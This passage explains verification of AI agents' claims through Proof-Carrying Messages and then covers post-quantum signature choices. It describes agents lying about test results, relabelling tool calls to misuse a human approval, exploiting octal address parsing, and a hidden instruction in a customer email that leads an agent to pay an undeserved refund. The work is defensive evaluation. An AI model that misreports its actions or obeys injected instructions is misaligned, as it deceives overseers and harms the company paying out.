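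*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the agent's operator issue the records and an independent custodian run the log, which makes it harder for the operator to alter past records. But the custodian doesn't watch the agent work, so it would still accept a false record. Better evidence requires someone other than the agent to observe the event.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

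In October 2026, Ghosh proposed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol in which an agent attaches evidence to each claim. PCM depends on a separate signer, a service that runs as another user or on another machine so that the agent can't control it.

1. Before A uses a tool, it asks the signer. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
2. If the call needs approval, the signer asks Alice and records her answer.
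3. For important calls, another program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer itself. A runs the remaining tools and reports their results.
4. The signer adds every record to an append-only Merkle log that A can't write to. It regularly signs the log's current root.
5. When A writes to B, it attaches the records that support each claim. Each record comes with an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that shows it is in the log.
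6. The signer adds the time and a nonce, then signs the whole message.
7. B checks everything using public keys it already has. It doesn't need to contact A or the signer.

Version 0.1 supports four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a particular server, and that it wrote a particular file. B gives each claim one of three results. This is how they apply to "the refund tests passed":

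| What the message contains | Result |
|---|---|
| A record that the executor ran this exact test command successfully | Proven |
| A's own report that the tests passed | Unproven |
| No evidence | Unproven |
| A record that the executor ran the tests and they failed | Failed |
| A genuine record that A has altered | Failed |
| A command written to report success whatever the tests find | Failed |

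B rejects a message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but some are unproven, B can accept the message as A's statement without treating the unproven claims as fact. This distinction matters because an honest agent may lack a record. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verifier marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

"Proven" has a narrow meaning here. The executor may have run the right command in a folder where A had changed the settings to skip the important tests. B therefore has to decide which test commands to accept and who controls the files they depend on.

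The evidence adds little delay for B, which checks a message in about a millisecond, but A has to wait about a second for the signer to sign a root that covers its latest records. A typical message with one claim is 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof.

### Why an agent's own report is never proof

Agent A's report that the tests passed goes into the same log as the executor's report, with an equally valid inclusion proof. But the log shows only that A made the report, and a deceived or mistaken agent can report a success that never happened, so PCM still treats the claim as unproven.

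The signer marks each result according to which program sent it. An agent can write "reported by the executor" inside its own result, but the verifier ignores that text. Software build platforms follow the same principle when they write their own records instead of trusting the job they run. In Ghosh's tests, all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report came out as unproven, although half were copies of honest claims.

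Approvals need more care because an agent names its own tool calls. Agent A could ask Alice for permission to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and then cite her approval as if it were for the refund. To show B what Alice approved, PCM requires three linked records: the signer's decision about the call, the signer's question to Alice, and her answer.

In an early test, the verifier still accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request. It left the receiving agent to compare the two amounts. Ghosh added an option that makes the verifier check whether the approval covers the request in the message.

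### Testing PCM with 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained one of 16 kinds of lies, such as invented events, altered records, expired grants and replayed messages. The benchmark also included models of other protocols. The table shows some of the results, along with how many of 83 honest messages each protocol accepted.

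| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 (100%) | 83 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 (100%) | 83 |
| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks | 682 (95.8%) | 83 |
| The signature on the message only | 643 (90.3%) | 83 |
| SCITT receipts | 550 (77.2%) | 83 |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 (71.5%) | 67 |
| AP2 | 504 (70.8%) | 67 |
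| AP2, SCITT and HTTP Message Signatures together | 365 (51.3%) | 67 |
| PCM | 10 (1.4%) | 69 |

All ten lies that PCM accepted cited real events that later events had superseded. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, even though the tests had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that the agent had written twice.

A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence that is old or that predates the last change to the code. For a file, it can hash its own copy and compare the hashes. Ghosh has also designed a stronger remedy for a later version, which would require the sender to include every record from the claimed event to the present. Hash links between the records would reveal any the sender left out. Each later record would add about a kilobyte to the message.

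PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh set before the first run. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, and PCM proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). The two exceptions were web requests that received a "page not found" reply. The agent had reached the server, as it claimed, but the executor had recorded each request as a failure, so the verifier rejected both honest messages.

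Another 12 honest messages counted as unproven because their senders cited a real approval without asking the verifier to check that it covered the request. PCM also marked 76 of the lies as unproven instead of rejecting them. A receiver that acted on unproven messages would accept 86 of the lies (12%), while one that refused them would turn away 14 of the 83 honest messages (17%).

The comparison with other protocols is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Ghosh designed PCM, chose the lies, and modelled the six rival protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. He added those models after seeing PCM's results. The lies also suit PCM's purpose, because 450 of them concern tests, servers or files, which AP2 and Verifiable Intent were never meant to check. Those two protocols caught most of the lies about approvals and grants.

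Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. He corrected the flaws behind 13 of them, added 47 messages to test the corrections, and reran the benchmark. The final error rate therefore doesn't show how PCM would perform against lies its designer hadn't thought of. An outside team could test that by writing its own lies.

### When two programs read the same address differently

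Seven of the lies in the first run exploited differences in how software reads a number with a leading zero. In the network address `0127.0.0.1`, some software reads 0127 as octal (base 8), which is 87 in decimal. The Mac that ran the tests ignored the zero and read 127.

When an agent requested this address, the Mac connected to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. PCM's verifier interpreted the same logged text as 87.0.0.1. The agent could therefore "prove" that it had contacted a machine it never reached, without forging a signature or altering a record.

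PCM now accepts such an address only as four ordinary decimal numbers without extra zeros. Likewise, it proves nothing from any other text that common programs are known to interpret differently. As a result, PCM marked eleven true messages in the benchmark as unproven because they used unusual spellings of an address.

Disagreements between verifiers are dangerous too. If a company runs two, an attacker can look for messages that only the more lenient one accepts. Ghosh's two verifiers at first gave different results for five of 879 messages, and after the corrections they agreed on all 926. Both verifiers come from the same project, so an independent team might still read the specification differently.

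### Who has to trust the signer

Under PCM, B must rely on the signer instead of agent A. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge records, approvals and messages, because version 0.1 uses the same key for all three. Independent witnesses who countersign the log's root can expose a rewritten history, but they don't check individual messages or grants. If B learns of a theft, it should stop accepting the key and treat everything it has accepted since the theft as unverified.

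B also relies on the executor to label its work correctly. If the executor recorded a successful web request under the name of a command-line tool, the record could appear to prove that the tests had passed.

Who runs the signer is especially important when A and B belong to different companies. If A's company runs it, B has good protection against a deceived agent but little against a dishonest company, which could make the signer record an approval that Alice never gave. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn more generally that agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

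The companies could have an outsider run the signer, but the outsider would then see many of their agents' actions. Ghosh discusses another option, in which the service that an agent calls signs its own receipt. For example, the server that holds order 81 could sign a statement that A fetched the order. B would then need to trust that server instead of A's company for this claim, but every service would have to take part.

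### Harmful requests within the limits

None of these systems can check whether a permitted request is a good idea. Suppose Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on order 81, and a customer who has already received a replacement emails A to ask for $120 as well. The email contains a hidden instruction to ignore the replacement. A fetches the order, the tests pass, and Alice's approval covers the amount. B finds every claim proven and pays a refund that the customer isn't entitled to.

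Alice can be misled too. A may ask for her approval without mentioning the replacement, and the signer will correctly record that she agreed to the terms she saw. She would be more likely to notice the replacement if the approval screen took the order's history directly from the company's server instead of from A.

A PCM grant also limits the amount of each request but not the total. If A sends five requests for $120 within the hour, each has a new nonce and is below $200, so all five pass the grant check. To limit the total, B has to keep its own record of what it has paid on order 81, or Alice has to approve a grant that names a single request.

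Tighter limits reduce the possible loss. For example, Alice could approve exactly $120 for one refund request, which would rule out both the larger amount and the repeats. But she would then have to look at every refund, which is the work the company wanted the agents to take over.

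## Choosing signatures that resist quantum computers

A signature protects a manifest or a refund request only while nobody can work out the signer's private key from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key for RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, the schemes behind most of today's certificates. Its owner could then sign datasets, Agent Cards and approvals in anyone's name, and the signatures would pass verification.

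Post-quantum signatures are meant to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data recommends them, and Dahme's vehicle-sound pipeline already uses one. However, they are larger than the old signatures, some are much slower, and one kind becomes unsafe if somebody copies the signer.

### What Shor's algorithm would break

An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a fast way for a quantum computer to find them. The method takes the powers of some number *a* and keeps only the remainders after division by *N*. These remainders repeat in a cycle, and the length of the cycle usually reveals the primes. With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, it works like this:

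1. The remainders of 7, 7<sup>2</sup>, 7<sup>3</sup> and 7<sup>4</sup> are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle length is 4.
2. Half of 4 is 2, and 7<sup>2</sup> leaves a remainder of 4.
3. The numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (For larger numbers, one more step extracts the factors from these two neighbours.)

For the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process many powers at once and extract the cycle length from them. A variant of the algorithm recovers private keys for ECDSA and Ed25519, which rely on a related problem.

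Hash functions have no such cycle to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, searches *n* possibilities in about √*n* steps. Instead of 2<sup>256</sup> steps, finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still too many to be feasible. Merkle roots and the shared-key codes in aiAuthZ therefore remain safe, though with a smaller margin.

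*Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (Mikhaiel and Ghadafi, 2026) cites a recent estimate that, under certain assumptions about the hardware, a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. No machine that large exists yet, and nobody knows when one will.

### RSA keys that fall to ordinary computers

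Short RSA keys can already be broken without a quantum computer. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit test number, and published the two primes in *RSA-896*. Claude helped him adapt existing software to run on graphics processors. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the job took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, or roughly 1,100 processors running at once.

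The public record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in just over two weeks, but that 2,048-bit keys are still beyond ordinary computers. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Teams that still accept 1,024-bit keys should stop now, whether or not they are worried about quantum computers.

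### Signatures based on lattices

The two signature standards that NIST (2024) published in August 2024 are called ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key consists of a table of numbers *A* and a value

*t* = *A* *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are secret lists of small numbers. Without *s*<sub>2</sub>, anyone could find *s*<sub>1</sub> with school algebra. The small errors in *s*<sub>2</sub> make the problem extremely hard. Leaving out some details that save space, signing works as follows:

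1. The signer picks a random *y*, computes *A* *y* and rounds it.
2. It hashes the message together with the rounded value to get a number *c*.
3. It computes *z* = *y* + *c* *s*<sub>1</sub>. If *z* could give away something about *s*<sub>1</sub>, it starts again with a new *y*.
4. The signature is *c* and *z*.

The receiver computes *A* *z* − *c* *t*, which equals *A* *y* − *c* *s*<sub>2</sub>. Because *c* *s*<sub>2</sub> is small, this rounds to the same value as *A* *y*, so hashing the rounded value with the message should give *c* again. A forger would have to find a suitably small *z* without knowing *s*<sub>1</sub>.

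FN-DSA, better known by its original name, Falcon, uses a different kind of lattice. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* describes how the signer hashes the message to a target point and then finds a lattice point close to it. Anyone can check that the point is on the lattice and near the target, but finding one near enough requires the private key. The signatures are much smaller than ML-DSA's, but signing is harder to program safely because it uses floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors can leak information about the key.

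The FN-DSA standard, FIPS 206, is not final. By September 2025, NIST staff had essentially finished a draft and were waiting for approval to release it. More than a year later, Mikhaiel and Ghadafi still describe the standard as in development, and an IETF draft gives late 2026 or early 2027 as its expected publication date. Developers who adopt Falcon now may have to change their software when the standard is published.

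### Signatures built only from hashes

SLH-DSA, XMSS and LMS rely only on hash functions. Their basic building block is a key that can sign only once.

1. The signer picks two random secrets, *x* and *y*, and hashes each of them 15 times. The two results are the public key.
2. To sign the number 9, it reveals *x* hashed 9 times and *y* hashed 6 times (15 − 9).
3. The receiver hashes the first value 6 more times and the other 9 more times, and checks that both match the public key.

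An attacker can hash forwards but not backwards. To turn the 9 into a 10, they could hash the first value once more, but they would also need *y* hashed only 5 times, and the earliest value the signer has revealed is *y* hashed 6 times.

The protection disappears if the signer uses the same key again. Signing the number 4 reveals *x* hashed 4 times and *y* hashed 11 times. The attacker now has the first chain from 4 onwards and the second from 6 onwards, and can forge signatures for 5, 6, 7 and 8. Real schemes use many more chains to sign a full hash, but reuse weakens them in the same way.

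XMSS and LMS prepare many one-time keys in advance and arrange them in a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the public key. An XMSS tree with 20 levels can sign about a million messages, and each signature is 2,820 bytes. Both schemes are "stateful", meaning the signer has to remember which keys it has used.

With SLH-DSA, the signer doesn't need to record which keys it has used, because there are so many that it can pick one in a way that looks random. The keys that sign messages can also be reused a few times, so a rare repeat does no real harm. The drawbacks are larger signatures and much slower signing.

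### Why a copied agent should not hold a stateful key

Suppose agent B signs with XMSS and has used 500 of its keys when the operator starts a second copy. Both copies have their counters at 500, so each signs its next message with key 501. An attacker who collects both signatures can search for another message that can be signed with the values they reveal, which takes far less work than breaking the hash function.

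Restoring a backup causes the same problem without any copying. If Tuesday's backup has the counter at 500 and B has reached 700 by Wednesday, restoring the backup makes B reuse 200 keys. Operators routinely copy, restart and restore agents. Nothing would look wrong when keys are reused, because all the signatures are valid.

The operator could give each copy its own range of keys, but restoring an old backup would still turn back the counter within that range. It is better to keep the key and counter in a hardware device that nobody can copy. NIST allows XMSS and LMS only with hardware that never exports the private key. For most agents, ML-DSA is simpler, since a copy of an ML-DSA key can sign any number of messages without weakening the key.

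Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*, nevertheless build a system for controlling agents on XMSS and hash chains. A user can limit how many messages an agent may send in a session. If the limit is 100, the agent starts from a secret value *s*<sub>0</sub> and hashes it 100 times:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = H(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>)

The user signs the last value in the chain, *s*<sub>100</sub>. The agent reveals *s*<sub>99</sub> with its first message, *s*<sub>98</sub> with the next, and so on, and the receiver checks each one by hashing it once. The chain runs out after 100 messages. Each value is only 32 bytes with SHA-256, so counting messages this way adds very little data.

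Avizheh and colleagues prove their protocol, MAGIQ, secure against an attacker who has a quantum computer and can clone agents it has taken over. They compare MAGIQ with SAGA, an earlier system that uses classical signatures, and judge the added overhead practical. But the security proof assumes that honest parties protect their keys and local state. An operator could accidentally break that assumption by restoring an honest agent from an old backup.

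### Sizes and speeds

*Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for six signature schemes on one desktop processor. Each scheme was used to sign 200 messages of 4,096 bytes. The post-quantum implementations came from the open-source library liboqs.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing (ms) | Verification (ms) |
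|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 65 | 71 | 0.053 | 0.084 |
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 | 0.799 | 0.048 |
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 655 | 0.210 | 0.059 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 470 | 0.491 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 23.1 | 1.41 |

The two SLH-DSA versions offer similar security, but the "s" version makes smaller signatures and the "f" version signs faster. Falcon signatures vary in length, so the table gives the average.

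The sizes for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA match NIST's standards. Older sources sometimes give pre-standard sizes for ML-DSA. For example, they may list 3,293 bytes for a signature from ML-DSA-65, the middle version, but the standard size is 3,309 bytes.

Speeds depend heavily on the software. Budzyn and colleagues state that ML-DSA is faster to verify than ECDSA, as it was in this benchmark. Mikhaiel and Ghadafi found the opposite, with verification taking 0.033 milliseconds for ECDSA and 0.046 for ML-DSA-44. They used a different elliptic curve with its own optimised library, and did not have the fastest version of ML-DSA.

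### One dataset and a million messages

Suppose the publisher of Office Faces signs the dataset's Merkle root once and wants the signature to remain secure for 20 years. If the 40,000 photographs average 2 megabytes each, the dataset takes up 80 gigabytes. An SLH-DSA-128s signature adds 7,856 bytes, about a ten-millionth of that. Signing takes half a second, and each later check takes half a millisecond. Even the strongest small-signature version, at 29,792 bytes, would make no noticeable difference, so the choice depends only on whether the scheme will still be secure in 2046.

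The overhead looks very different for a company whose agents send a million signed messages a day and keep them all. The next table scales the benchmark's figures to that volume.

| Scheme | Signatures per day | Signatures per year | Processor time for a day's signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 71 MB | 26 GB | 53 seconds |
| Falcon-512 | 655 MB | 239 GB | 3.5 minutes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2.4 GB | 883 GB | 1.8 minutes |
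| SLH-DSA-128s | 7.9 GB | 2.9 TB | 5.4 days |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17.1 GB | 6.2 TB | 6.4 hours |

The ML-DSA signature on a 500-byte refund request is nearly five times as large as the request. Signing with SLH-DSA-128s would keep more than five processor cores busy around the clock. An XMSS key with 20 levels would run out of signatures in about 25 hours.

Signatures can be harder to send than to store. Budzyn and colleagues warn that certificates make this worse, because opening a connection involves several signatures and public keys, and the larger ones may need extra round trips. This is a particular problem for drones and other devices with weak connections. In a simulation by Salehi and colleagues, cars sent compressed model updates of about 3.7 kilobytes. An ML-DSA-44 signature adds 65% to the size of such an update, and an SLH-DSA-128f signature is more than four times as large as the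 update. The researchers found that larger signatures made delivery less reliable when the updates were this small.

Ledgers that keep every signature would also grow faster with post-quantum schemes. Mikhaiel and Ghadafi estimate that five large blockchains would be 79–229% bigger today if they had always used Falcon-512, the most compact post-quantum scheme they tested.

The company can save storage by signing its archive in batches. It collects 1,000 messages, builds a Merkle tree over them and signs only the root. At a million messages a day, that takes 1,000 signatures, which even SLH-DSA-128s can produce in about eight minutes. But each batch takes almost a minute and a half to fill, which is too long for B to wait for a refund request. The agents can sign live messages with a faster scheme and use batches only for the archive. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages allow a similar split,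 with an optional SLH-DSA key for the log's roots.

### "Harvest now, forge later"

Security agencies have long warned that spies may be storing encrypted messages today to decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. *AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) extends this warning to signed models and datasets and calls the threat "harvest now, forge later". Its argument comes down to three premises:

1. Someone will have to rely on a signed record for years.
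2. During that time, an attacker becomes able to work out the signer's private key.
3. Nothing except the signature itself shows when the signer made it.

If all three hold, an attacker in 2040 could compute the Office Faces publisher's old ECDSA key, sign a doctored set of photographs and date the manifest 2026. An auditor could not tell the forged manifest from the real one. The publisher could also disown a genuine manifest by claiming someone had forged it.

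The name is slightly misleading, because the attacker doesn't have to harvest anything. The public key is enough, and publishers give that to everyone.

One good objection to the comparison with encryption is that a signature forged in the future works only if someone still accepts the old key. An encrypted message is different because its owner can do nothing to protect it once a spy has copied it. If every receiver stops accepting ECDSA before a large quantum computer arrives, the forgeries won't work. Agent B rejects any request more than 300 seconds old, so a quantum computer in 2040 poses no threat to a refund it paid in 2026.

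Archives can't use this defence so easily. An auditor who rejects every ECDSA signature in 2040 also rejects genuine manifests from 2026, and may need those manifests to find out which models were trained on a poisoned dataset. Some devices that can't be updated will also keep accepting old keys. Long-lived records are therefore at risk, but their owners still have time to protect them, unlike the owners of stolen secrets. Owners of records signed with 1,024-bit RSA keys in the early 2000s have less time, because those signatures are already close to being forgeable.

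### Timestamps, logs and signing again

The usual remedy is to get independent evidence of when a signature existed. A timestamping service takes the hash of a signed record, adds the time, and signs both:

*T* = Sign(service's private key, H(manifest ‖ signature) ‖ time)

The service must use a scheme that will outlast the original signature, because otherwise the attacker could forge the timestamp as well. For Office Faces, it could work like this:

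1. In 2026, the publisher signs the manifest with ECDSA.
2. In 2030, an archive checks that signature, and a timestamping service signs the hash of the manifest and signature with SLH-DSA.
3. In 2040, an attacker breaks ECDSA.
4. In 2046, an auditor checks the timestamp and sees that the publisher's signature already existed in 2030, when nobody could have forged it.

A manifest forged in 2041 would have no timestamp from 2030. The auditor still has to trust the service not to backdate timestamps, so an archive with valuable records might use two services.

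One timestamp can cover a whole archive. An archive of 10,000 manifests can put them and their signatures in a Merkle tree and have the timestamping service sign the root. Before SLH-DSA or SHA-256 becomes doubtful, the archive repeats the process with newer schemes. Replacing the hash function requires the photographs themselves, because the archive has to hash them again.

A transparency log can supply the same evidence. Suppose the publisher enters the manifest in a log in 2026 and several independent organisations save the log's root that week. In 2046, an auditor can check the manifest against the saved roots using only hashes, even if an attacker has since broken the log's signature.

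The publisher can also sign the old manifest again with a new key. This is simple, but the new signature shows only that the publisher vouched for the manifest when it signed again. This option isn't available if the publisher has gone out of business. Signing again too late can even do harm, since a publisher that signs whatever it finds in its archive after 2040 might give a forgery a valid new signature.

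### A new attack on lattices

Post-quantum schemes could also have weaknesses. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking the kind of lattice that ML-DSA relies on. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic's researchers found the method with unreleased Claude models.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Some of its members had seen them in advance. For certain lattices, the attack takes about *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps, where *n* measures the size of each structured part. Cryptographers had expected the number of steps to grow much faster. But ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by using more parts, so the result doesn't directly give a faster attack on it. The attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup>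 quantum operations to break even ML-DSA-44, the smallest version.

The group expects others to improve the attack soon. It still recommends moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break today's signatures with far less effort. It advises choosing the highest security level each application can support and making schemes easy to replace.

Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the result may also affect FN-DSA. He advises existing users of these schemes to do nothing for now, because he sees a mistake made while rushing to change keys as the greater danger. He is more cautious about new deployments and suggests watching for NIST guidance.

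SLH-DSA, XMSS and LMS don't use lattices, so the attack doesn't affect them. This supports the approach that *AI Supply Chain Security* suggested in May 2026, before the attack was known. The paper proposes ML-DSA for signing models and pipeline records in daily use, and describes SLH-DSA as a conservative option for archives. Nobody has yet tested its framework in practice. The NSA's list of approved schemes for national security systems leaves out SLH-DSA, so suppliers to those systems can't rely on it alone.

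NIST may soon make SLH-DSA more practical. In 2026 it proposed six more versions of the scheme for keys that sign only a limited number of times, which allows smaller trees. A publisher that signs a few dataset releases a year would be well within such a limit.

### Two signatures on the same record

A hybrid signature is two signatures on the same data, usually one classical and one post-quantum. The receiver accepts the data only if both are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. This protects against a flaw in the newer post-quantum scheme that an attacker could exploit with an ordinary computer.

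Combining ECDSA with a post-quantum signature adds little overhead. Mikhaiel and Ghadafi found that adding ECDSA to ML-DSA-44 made signatures 2.9% larger and signing 12% slower. Verification time rose 72%, to 0.079 milliseconds. With Falcon-512, signatures grew by 10.8% and verification time roughly doubled.

*AI Supply Chain Security* recommends hybrid signatures partly because older software can still check the classical half. This makes them easier to introduce, but software that checks only ECDSA isn't protected by the ML-DSA signature. An attacker who breaks ECDSA could get that software to accept a forged record with no valid ML-DSA signature.

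A hybrid of ECDSA and ML-DSA is also a poor choice for a 20-year archive, because a quantum computer would break ECDSA and leave the record dependent on ML-DSA alone. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For Office Faces, the publisher could sign the root with both ML-DSA-44 and SLH-DSA-128s. The two signatures total 10,276 bytes, and an attacker would need to break both a lattice-based scheme and a hash-based one.

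### Government deadlines

NIST released its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on October 27, 2026. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2030, meaning organisations may still use them but accept some risk, and will disallow them after 2035. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the deprecation applies to all approved key sizes, so switching to a longer RSA key won't help. US federal agencies have an earlier target of 2031 for digital signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

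These dates may already be too late. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that AI developers had privately told the agency about discoveries that affect current cryptography. The NSA did not reveal which schemes are affected. US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted by Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British and Australian agencies joined the call for a faster transition. Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, backed it in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

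Without details, a company can't tell how much earlier it needs to act. It can start with the keys that are hardest to replace, such as its certificate authority's keys and those built into devices, and with records that have to last. If the publisher of Office Faces signs a manifest with ECDSA today and wants to use it until 2046, it would be relying on that signature for 11 years after NIST's approval of the scheme ends.
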